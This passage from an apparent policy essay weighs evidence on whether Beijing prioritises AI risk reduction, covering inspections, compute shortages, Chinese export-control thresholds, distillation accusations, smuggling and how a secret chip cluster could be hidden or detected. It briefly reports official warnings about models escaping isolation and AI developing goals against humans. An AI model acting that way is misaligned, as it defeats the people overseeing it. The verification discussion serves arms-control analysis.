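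Leicht and Singer think that Beijing's September rejection of a slowdown reflected geopolitics, and that its position could change as Chinese companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If those signs increased while American pressure stayed the same, and Beijing still refused to discuss verification, fear of containment would become a less convincing explanation for its refusal.

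### China's record with inspectors

China's behaviour under earlier agreements gives a rough base rate for how often it accepts inspectors when fear of AI is not a factor.

China's record on nuclear inspections and disclosure is mixed. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it had no duty under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, but in 1988 it agreed to let them visit civilian facilities chosen from a list that China draws up. In 2002 it became the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to bring an Additional Protocol into force. These protocols require a country to report more and, in states without nuclear weapons, let inspectors visit more places. China's version is much weaker and mainly concerns its nuclear dealings with such states. China also used to publish the size of its civilian plutonium stock every year, but the last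 figure it published was for 2016.

This shows that China will voluntarily accept inspectors when it can keep them away from its weapons, and that it may withdraw voluntary openness later. The comparison with AI fails because China can keep power reactors physically separate from warheads, while the same data centre and model may serve both a bank and an army.

China accepted more under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it joined when the treaty took effect in 1997. It has declared its relevant factories and received hundreds of routine inspections. It also accepted the principle of challenge inspections, although no member has ever requested one. This suggests that China can tolerate foreign inspectors inside commercial plants. But China wanted to be rid of chemical weapons, and it has no comparable wish to be rid of advanced AI. It had renounced the weapons, and the treaty obliged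 Japan to destroy the shells that its army had abandoned on Chinese soil.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would ban all nuclear explosions. China signed it in 1996 but has not ratified it. Neither has the United States, whose Senate voted it down in 1999. China hosts monitoring stations for the treaty, but during the negotiations it tried to make on-site inspections harder to launch. The final text requires 30 of the 51 members of an executive council to approve an inspection. China seems to prefer distant sensors to inspectors on its soil. Sensors can do much of the verification for a test ban because a nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, but an AI training run produces no such signal.

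China has never let foreigners inspect its nuclear arsenal. When the first Trump administration asked it to join arms talks with Russia, China declined, arguing that its forces were far smaller. A weaker power has more reason to keep its forces secret, because it may not want its rival to know exactly how weak it is.

In 1993, the United States claimed that the Chinese cargo ship *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China eventually allowed a search in a Saudi port with American experts present. The searchers found no such chemicals, but the United States refused to apologise. The episode shows that China will sometimes accept an intrusive search to clear its name, but it also gave Chinese officials a reason to doubt that passing an inspection would satisfy the United States.

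These cases are too few and too different to yield a percentage. Broadly, China has admitted inspectors when an international body did the work and China either could wall off its secrets or had already given up the weapon. It has kept them out when it was behind and secrecy helped protect it. Frontier AI is closer to the second situation. Judging by its record, China would refuse to open its labs whatever its leaders thought about AI, so agreeing to open them would be a real departure.

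### Refusal, and an offer of equal access

The American record is another reason not to infer too much from a Chinese refusal. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because inspectors might learn the secrets of its drug and biotechnology companies. The American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. The Fudan University analysis noted that in May 2026 the Pentagon agreed to run the AI of eight companies on its classified networks. No foreign inspector could expect access to those networks.

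Anthropic has warned about AI catastrophe for years and has given evaluators more access than its competitors have, but it still would not show a committee of an allied parliament the evidence behind METR's report. So a Chinese government that fears AI catastrophe may well keep similar evidence from a rival.

The hawk's case would be much stronger if Washington offered Beijing the same access it was requesting for itself and Beijing declined. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that China would give up some AI progress to reduce the risk. If Washington demanded access without offering any, a China willing to make that sacrifice might refuse 95% of the time and an unwilling one 98%. A refusal would lower the observer's estimate only to 49%. If Washington offered equal access, the willing China might refuse 40% of the time and the unwilling one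 85%. A refusal would lower the estimate to 32%, and an acceptance would raise it to 80%.

Even a China willing to accept inspections might refuse a reciprocal offer fairly often, because the same rules can hurt one side more than the other. Counting chips on both sides would favour Washington, since it would reveal a Chinese shortage and an American abundance. American companies probably have more algorithmic secrets to lose, so access to labs would favour Beijing. An offer covering both chips and labs would be a fairer test of China's willingness.

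Washington would also have to be able to honour the offer, so American labs and security agencies would need to have agreed to it beforehand. That would be a large change from their conduct so far. As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have made such an offer, so Beijing has not yet faced this test.

The inspectors should also come from a body that neither country controls, use tools that both have tried, and report only whether each side is complying, not the underlying data. Withholding the data would remove much of the fear that inspections are a means of containing China. If Beijing still declined and proposed no alternative, a cooperation advocate should become noticeably more doubtful about the priority claim, but not about whether Chinese leaders believe the danger is real.

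Beijing might instead make a counter-offer, such as starting with chip counts under the United Nations and leaving the labs until later. The counter-offer's value would depend on whether inspectors could still discover a violation. Showing them only sites that China had picked would repeat its nuclear arrangement and would not reassure anyone worried about the sites left off the list.

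## Voluntary limits on computing power

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and China is short of them. This makes it hard for China to show that it is limiting its training runs by choice, even if it is. A Chinese lab might train smaller models than its American rivals because its government fears AI or because it can't get enough chips, and the two cases look the same from outside. Inspectors could report how large the training runs were, but not whether Beijing had chosen to keep them that size.

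### The size of the shortage

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of the largest data centres in China, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. At that ratio, a training run that took 30 days at Colossus 2 would take about 14 months at Horinger. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

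The 7% figure compares two sites, and the national totals are much less certain. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, published in July 2026, says nobody has a high-confidence estimate of how much AI computing power China has. Satellite photos of a data centre don't show which chips are inside or how heavily the owner uses them.

Chinese chips are also less capable. At the World AI Conference in July, engineers repeatedly told researchers that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). One engineer rated them below Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Chinese labs therefore still trained their frontier models largely on foreign chips, accessed through partners abroad.

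A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 could close much of that route. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, advanced AI chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

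If Chinese labs release fewer frontier models in 2027, the obvious explanation will be their shortage of computing power, and cooperation advocates could not fairly present the slowdown as restraint. But the shortage also weakens the hawkish argument that Beijing is unconcerned because it has set no ceiling on training runs. The lack of a ceiling would be stronger evidence if Chinese labs could easily exceed one.

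### The September exchange over pacing

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 was the clearest test so far of Chinese interest in slowing down, but its terms made it a poor test. It appealed for Chinese cooperation and also asked Washington to keep the chip controls. The two countries were already quarrelling about AI, as three US security agencies had accused Chinese developers a few days earlier of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of American models.

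The *Global Times* editorial that made the Cold War charge, published on Sunday, called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun made the "fearmongering" remark on Monday and also said that all parties should work together on AI. The Commerce Ministry was harsher, calling the essay further proof that the United States sought "technological hegemony in AI".

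*Global Times* also quoted three Chinese specialists, whose comments Stan summarises. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe its technology as deciding national security and the future of civilisation.

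A hawk can take all this as indifference to risk. Beijing could have rejected the chip controls and still welcomed a slowdown in principle or proposed one on other terms, and a government that feared a catastrophe would have had a motive to do so. None of the published replies addressed Amodei's argument about the danger itself. Months earlier, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations had described China's willingness to make and keep robust AI safety commitments as low.

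The lack of a counter-offer from Beijing is the strongest part of this argument, but it is limited evidence. Beijing was responding within two days to a company executive, and the US government had made no proposal for it to accept. That same Sunday, President Trump had played down calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

Scott Singer thinks the reply reflected rivalry and may change as Chinese companies see catastrophic risks in their own models. In his exchange with Anton Leicht, he points to fierce Chinese opposition to any American attempt to contain the country's economic development. Because his reading predicts a change, events could prove it wrong, so it can't fairly be accused of excusing everything.

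Another Chinese document from the same Monday, 14 September, supports him in part. While Guo was complaining of fearmongering, TC260 released the third version of its safety framework, which warns about models that escape isolation and AI that improves itself. So at least some Chinese officials took seriously the dangers Amodei described. But the framework does not show that anyone above them would slow down, and the hawk's point about priorities still holds.

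### Second place

Peter Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein argue that China will refuse any pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. Amodei's terms came close to that, because if both countries slowed down while the chip controls stayed, the United States would keep its lead and China would lose its best chance of closing the gap. Even a frightened Chinese government would therefore have had a reason to say no.

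An indifferent government would refuse the deal because it would be accepting limits to reduce a danger it didn't care about. A worried government would fear both losing control of AI and living under a rival with better AI. The deal would ease the first fear but make the second permanent, so a worried government might well refuse too. Since both kinds of government would probably refuse, the September reply is weak evidence of which kind China has.

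Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) gives an example of this second fear. In Beijing, the American columnist who wrote it told a Chinese counterpart that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is one person's reply, not official policy, but it shows how someone in Beijing could see an arms agreement as a step toward losing to the United States.

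Salib's approach is partly at odds with Anthropic's preference for negotiating from a large lead. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) treated China's progress as a reason for the United States to collaborate. Their 2026 proposal combines the two ideas by backing a mutual deal with a threat of throttling. The threat might produce an agreement, but the agreement would be weaker evidence that China is concerned about catastrophe, since China could sign only to escape throttling.

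The form of a limit matters as much as the threat behind it. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power and China has 10. If each gives up half, they have 50 and 5, and China still has a tenth as much. A single ceiling on the size of training runs, by contrast, stops the leader first. The table shows four cases.

| Limit | Cost to the United States | Cost to China | What Chinese consent would show |
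|---|---|---|---|
| Both cut computing power by the same proportion | Slower progress, lead intact | Slower progress, no chance to catch up | A good deal about priorities, but refusal is likely on either reading |
| One ceiling, above anything China can train | Loses its largest runs | None for now | Almost nothing |
| One ceiling, below what China can train | Loses its largest runs | Loses its largest runs | Some willingness to pay, mixed with a wish to hold America back |
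| China caps its own runs alone | None | Falls further behind | Strong evidence, though even a worried China would seldom do it |

Beijing could propose a worldwide ceiling on computing power at a level that only American labs had reached. Hawks would be right to discount such a proposal, because it would sound like a sacrifice without requiring Chinese labs to cut back.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by ABC News, raised the Chinese side of the problem. She asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington wants it while restricting China's access to frontier computing power. Neither government has publicly given an answer that deals with China's shortage.

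### Announcement No. 48

Beijing did put a number that resembles a limit on computing power in a draft rule about exports. On 16 October 2026 the ministries of commerce and of science and technology published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The official text from the commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), would add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. It would ban the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26.

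The article by 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out the thresholds for large models. The core technology of a model would need an export licence if it met any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets;
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

About 26,000 H100 chips running at half their top speed would take three months to perform 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is 100 times the ceiling in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, and about 25 times the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1.

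Other entries cover AI agents that meet conditions such as breaking a task into 20 or more steps or coordinating at least 60 agents at once. The draft would ban exports of models trained on what Chinese law calls core national data, and of high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work.

The thresholds cover fewer models than they seem to, because the announcement excludes technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. Of the Chinese models 荣 discusses, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The exclusion applies to DeepSeek's model and the open versions of Kimi and Qwen, so only ERNIE 5.0, the one closed model of the four, is plainly subject to control.

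Chinese companies could also keep selling access to their models abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through programming interfaces, which let customers send requests to a model that stays on the company's own servers.

Most importantly, the draft does not limit training. A lab could train a model with 10²⁷ operations in China, use it to develop the next one and sell access to it around the world without an export licence. The 10²⁶ threshold only restricts which models may leave the country, and passing it does not trigger a safety test.

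### Safety or industrial policy

The commerce ministry gave safety as its first reason for the AI entries. In answers carried by 凤凰网, its spokesperson said that AI tools for writing and mutating malicious code could be used against critical infrastructure and defence systems, and could harm humanity's common security if non-state groups obtained them. The spokesperson said the aim was to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. This explanation matches at least part of the list, because the draft would ban exports of those tools and restrict exports of AI that helps find software weaknesses.

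The rest of the design suggests a competitive motive more than concern about catastrophe. The same announcement included controls on solar-cell production, which have nothing to do with AI catastrophe, and this suggests a general policy of guarding technologies in which China is strong. The ranking condition also tracks a model's competitive position more closely than its danger. As models improve, the model ranked eleventh next year may be more dangerous than the one ranked fifth today, yet it could leave China freely if it met neither of the other conditions. The spokesperson also said officials would remove technologies from the list once they were no longer advanced. A dangerous tool can stay dangerous after better ones appear, although controlling it achieves less if everyone already has it.

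The draft's treatment of open models is even harder to explain as a safety measure. The spokesperson promised automatic licences, issued almost on request, to companies that release AI technology as open source. But Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them. A government worried mainly about terrorists with hacking tools would scrutinise open releases most closely, because nobody can recall them. The draft is instead stricter when a company licenses a closed model to one known foreign customer.

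Automatic licences would also go to Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad, have chips made abroad or use foreign resources for joint research. These concessions would help labs get round the chip shortage, which is the opposite of voluntarily limiting computing power.

The events leading up to the draft also fit industrial policy. 荣 traces the draft partly to the case of Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026. 荣 describes the new rules as the start of a phase in which technological sovereignty comes first. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also spoke of national security and of keeping core technologies from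 leaving the country.

American rules probably also influenced the draft. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's most capable models, and by early July Chinese officials were discussing export restrictions with their own companies, according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm. The threshold also has an American precedent. A Biden administration rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration abandoned that May, applied export controls to closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more and exempted published ones. The Chinese spokesperson's claim that the draft followed common international practice was fair on this point.

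In July, according to a press summary by OODA Loop, the commerce ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreigners' ability to download model weights, which would have been closer to a safety rule. By October the draft made open release easy. The Jamestown Foundation explains Beijing's support for open weights as a hedge against American bans on computing exports. If that is right, the chip shortage pushed the ministry away from the stricter option.

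Before the draft appeared, ChinaTalk's contributors had suggested a further motive while forecasting how Beijing would handle the first Chinese model with hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos. One gave a 65% chance that officials would give ministries and trusted companies access before the public. Another thought it most likely, at 45%, that the state would keep the model secret. The first argued that open release brings Beijing only diffuse benefits, while the harm falls on a security apparatus that does not want hacking tools to spread. A ban on exporting such tools would suit that apparatus, which would keep its own access to them.

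The draft may not have a single purpose. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese rules routinely commit the state to equal emphasis on development and security, and that officials insist on having both even when the two conflict. Hawks and cooperation advocates don't need to settle the draft's purpose, because an unconcerned government would probably have written much the same text. Announcement No. 48 is therefore modest evidence that Beijing worries about AI-assisted hacking, and almost no evidence that it would slow its own development.

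### After the comment period

The public could comment until 15 November. In the meantime, companies had to register any sale, licensing or foreign takeover of a listed technology and state who would receive it and for what purpose. The first reported results were permissive. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than two weeks later.

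Catherine Thorbecke concluded in her Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was making clear it could shut off the outflow of open AI, but was not doing so. That power could serve safety later, because officials who know which companies plan to release what, and to whom, are better placed to stop a dangerous release than those who learn of it from the news.

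The ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December. They opened an earlier revision for comment on 2 January 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, and CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) dates the final version to that July. At the same pace, the AI entries would become final around the end of April 2027.

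The automatic licence for open releases is the part to check then. If the final text withheld the licence from models that had failed a test for dangerous abilities, Beijing would be giving up some of the influence it gains from open models, and the safety explanation would become much stronger. A higher parameter threshold or a shorter list of solar equipment would not be evidence either way.

### Limits that would be informative

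A ceiling on training runs would be good evidence for the priority claim if it stopped a lab that had enough chips for a larger run. National figures can't show whether that happened, but a single company's conduct might. Alibaba, for example, uses many chips to serve its cloud customers and could move some of them to training. If regulators kept its next model smaller than its last while its stock of chips was growing, a chip shortage would not explain the smaller model.

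Beijing might still have other reasons for such a cap, including saving electricity, keeping chips free for paying customers or pushing labs to use Huawei's chips. The details of the cap would help to show which reason applied. If it covered only foreign chips, it would be industrial policy, and if officials lifted it when more chips arrived, it would be rationing. A cap that covered every chip, and that officials lifted when a lab passed a safety test, would be hard to explain without concern about what the model might do.

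Better algorithms would also weaken a fixed cap over time. A hawk could reasonably ask for a cap that fell each year, or for tests of the models trained under it.

While it is still short of chips, China could pass a law setting a public ceiling on computing power that its labs cannot yet reach, with penalties for exceeding it. The law would require no sacrifice at first, so it should change few minds. It would become useful a few years later, when Chinese chip production had improved and the ceiling began to constrain the labs, because everyone could then see whether officials enforced it or quietly raised it.

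Restraint would also be informative if it lasted after American controls eased. Trump's decision in December 2025 to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China partly tested this. Rush Doshi, a former White House adviser on China, called the choice to export American hardware "possibly decisive in the AI race", as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported. Chinese companies then reportedly ordered more than 2 million of the chips, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 2 million of them could carry out more than 70 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once.

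The orders suggest that the companies had been short of chips rather than restraining themselves. They do not prove a race, because companies also need chips to serve customers, and they are weaker evidence about the government, which had turned away the less powerful H20. Restraint would be easier to identify if the stock of chips grew while training runs stayed the same size. Observers would need at least a year or two to tell, because data centres take time to build and a delay can look like caution.

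Hawks would object to this trial because, if the United States supplied the chips and China then raced, the United States would have given up its lead to run it. Giving Chinese companies access to chips outside China would be less risky, because the supplier could cut it off. The rule of 19 November already requires licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies. Washington could offer some of those licences on condition that no Chinese customer runs a training job above an agreed size and that the data centre's operator can check this.

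Chinese labs would want the computing power whatever they thought of the limit, so their acceptance would show little about their concern. Beijing's response would show more, especially if it agreed to apply the same limit to training inside China, because it would then be giving up training runs that no American licence could prevent. American operators could confirm compliance only abroad, so checking it inside China would still require inspectors.

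## Evidence of a secret race for advanced AI

A Chinese limit on training would mean little if the state were secretly training a larger model elsewhere. Hawks worry about this, and the discovery of one such project could discredit years of reassuring Chinese statements. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have shown publicly that such a programme exists. American officials have documented copying, smuggling and military work, which people sometimes treat as equivalent to a secret programme.

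### What counts as covert racing

Covert racing means secretly pursuing advanced AI while publicly calling for restraint, or after accepting limits. A company that announces it is racing is competing openly. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, for example, has publicly called superintelligence "the ultimate goal" (Jamestown Foundation, 2025). Companies that copy a rival's model usually hide this only from the rival, and several of the Chinese companies accused of it have published the resulting models for anyone to download.

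Ordinary military secrecy is harder to distinguish from covert racing. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had trained defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models. According to Anthropic, the Chinese military has also bought DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The US military has reason to worry about both, but neither is a secret attempt to build the world's most capable AI. A military project would count as covert racing if it trained its own frontier model on the scale of the leading labs while Beijing was calling for restraint.

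China has accepted no limit on AI training, so a secret programme today would break no promise. But a secret crash programme would be hard to reconcile with what Chinese officials have said. Xi has said he wants AI to stay under human control, and the Foreign Ministry has condemned "vicious competition", though neither statement commits China to slow down. Discovery of such a programme now would be evidence mainly against the priority claim. If China had already signed a limit, the discovery would reveal a breach and also be strong evidence against the reliability claim.

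### Whether China wants human-level AI at all

A government will race in secret for advanced AI only if it wants the technology. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that several AI experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI, or human-level AI, is achievable and will matter enormously.

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, argued for this view in The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026). He thinks China is running several races at once. Its companies want to keep pace with American models, but they also want models that are cheap to run, widely used and built into robots. Chan estimated that the best Chinese models were three to nine months behind the best American ones. He thinks the Chinese are hoping that very good models, built into services such as food delivery, will be enough. Brookings'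 *China is running multiple AI races* adds that Chinese robotaxi services are spreading to cities around the world and that Chinese firms are competing to mass-produce humanoid robots.

*Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) similarly describes a government intent on spreading AI through the economy in forms it can monitor and steer. *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025) contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

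The opposing case is that Beijing wants both AGI and wide use of AI. The Jamestown Foundation argued in October 2025 that China was pursuing the two in a single state-directed project, and cited Wu's remark as a sign of how the party-state now thinks. But Wu runs a company that was competing for investors and engineers, so his ambitions are poor evidence of the Politburo's. In 2026 the release of two very strong Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, prompted a contributor to The Wire China to argue that Beijing's focus on deployment does not imply a lack of interest in AGI.

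The state's own plans are ambiguous. The five-year plan published in March 2026 calls for exploring ways to develop *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which many translators render as "artificial general intelligence". In an online discussion titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one reader objected that Chinese AI plans have used the phrase since 2017 and that it may be better translated as "general-purpose AI", which need not match people at everything. One reply was that a five-year plan carries more weight than earlier documents because it sets priorities that usually affect officials' promotions. Even so, the phrase takes up less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages, and the plan calls only for exploring ways to develop the technology. The plan is therefore weak evidence that AGI is a state goal, and even weaker evidence that China has a crash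 programme to build it.

Lab leaders have become more explicit. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, November 2026) reports that Zhipu (Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies now seem to take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

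The same post describes a 16 November article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, which warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie specialist, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down. Some readers may take the article as the journal's own view.

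By late 2026, several Chinese labs were openly aiming at AGI. The evidence about the leadership's aims was thinner and pointed mostly to wide use of AI. Hawks can't easily dismiss the warning in the *Qiushi* article as a show for foreigners, because party officials read the journal. The article also makes it harder for cooperation advocates to explain the lack of restraint by saying that such warnings have not reached the party.

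### The distillation advisory

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The companies allegedly used distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The agencies say the six have extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, through millions of requests since at least late 2024. To get round regional bans, the companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

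The agencies believe distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and is meant to close the gap with American models. They think the Chinese government probably knew about it, which is a weaker charge than saying officials ordered it.

The advisory's dates are not fully consistent. The agencies date DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of copied models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. This casts some doubt on the advisory's precision but much less on its main charge, because Chinese researchers have described similar work.

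AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said this technique, called distillation, appeals to teams short of computing power because they can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it many times. Government documents encouraged distillation in general but did not tell companies to distil American models.

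Beijing has denied the accusation and defended distillation. In July 2026, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, the Commerce Ministry rejected the claim and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to a translator's note to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. In its reply to the September advisory, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry added that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry dismissed the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears".

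Chinese officials were a little more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that some of the copying could amount to theft of intellectual property. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where theft had occurred, but made no concrete commitments. The same official said the US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, AsiaOne reported. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

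None of this shows much about whether China's leaders fear a catastrophe. Copying saves money and scarce chips, so the government would probably tolerate it whether or not it was worried. Beijing's requirements for the copied models would be more informative. A distilled model can lack the original's safeguards, and a government concerned about misuse would want its companies to replace any that are missing and test the result.

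Relying on distillation also fits poorly with a secret attempt to take the lead. A lab that learns from a rival model's answers needs the rival to stay ahead, and the technique cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. If Washington is right that distillation is the main reason China has kept close, an American slowdown would slow Chinese labs too, because they would have fewer new abilities to copy. That weakens the hawks' argument that America can't pause because China would pull ahead, unless Chinese labs could soon learn to do without copying.

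In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly found that much of China's apparent progress relies on capabilities extracted from American models. It also judged that Beijing backs the free release of Chinese models to make other countries depend on them. A state that gives its models away to win influence is competing hard, but in the open. The committee's report has a public annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force, and a classified annex that outsiders cannot assess.

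### Smuggled chips and computing abroad

American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing advanced chips to China. Anthropic cites this case and reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model, as of May 2026, on chips that the United States bans from sale to China. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and campaigns for tighter controls, but the criminal charges do not rely on its claims. Lawfare reports that Huawei had most of its Ascend AI chips made in Taiwan, in violation of sanctions.

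Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained models in South-East Asian data centres. Doing so did not breach American export law, which until November 2026 covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them.

Like distillation, these practices show how much Chinese companies want to catch up. The smugglers work in secret to evade American law, which China never agreed to obey, so their secrecy shows little about how Beijing would treat a promise of its own. Hawks can reasonably answer that a state with so much control over its companies could stop the smuggling if it wished, and that the networks would still exist if China later signed a limit. The networks would make such a limit much harder to verify, because they show that billions of dollars' worth of chips can move without accurate sales records.

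Theft of AI secrets raises the same question of motive. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The case is about commercial gain, and companies would want a rival's designs regardless of their government's views on loss of control.

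### Finding a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips

Suppose the Chinese state secretly assembled 100,000 H100s. Running at half their top speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over three weeks, enough to train a model at the threshold in China's draft export rules. Nvidia's specifications give a maximum of about 10.2 kilowatts for a server holding eight of these chips, so the cluster's 12,500 servers would draw:

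12,500 × 10.2 kilowatts ≈ 128 megawatts

Cooling and electrical losses might add a quarter, for a total of about 160 megawatts. The estimate is close to the 150 megawatts that the Tennessee Valley Authority approved in 2024 for Elon Musk's company xAI, which had built a cluster of about 100,000 such chips in Memphis.

The figure would be higher with Huawei's chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a Huawei system of 384 chips draws 559 kilowatts and performs about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Matching 100,000 H100s would take about 330 of these systems, which would draw roughly 185 megawatts without cooling and 230 with it.

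That is a lot of power for one building but a small fraction of China's supply. According to Chhabra, the country added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, or about 2,500 times what the H100 cluster would need, so the cluster would not be noticeable in national electricity statistics. He also says China has roughly twice the capacity it uses, so the cluster would not cause shortages that neighbours might notice.

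Satellites would do better because they could photograph the building, its substation and its cooling equipment. Their infrared sensors could also detect the heat that nearly all of the chips' electricity turns into. But a large aluminium smelter draws several times as much power and also runs hot, so a state could hide the cluster on an industrial site. More simply, it could put the chips in a commercial data centre that analysts already knew about, where satellite images would show nothing new.

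Analysts could use local power records to tell a training run from a smelter, because thousands of chips working in step make power demand rise and fall in a distinctive pattern. But Chinese state companies run the grid, so outsiders would need a leak or a spy to get the records.

Counting chips could reveal a hidden cluster even if nobody knew where it was, but nobody has an accurate enough count of China's chips. An analyst would add up the chips China has made, bought and smuggled, then subtract those in known use. The cluster would equal only 5% of the 2 million H200s that Chinese companies reportedly ordered, so a small error in the count could hide it. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the cluster would cost $3.1 billion. The servers in the Supermicro case were worth most of that, although nothing suggests that they all went to one place.

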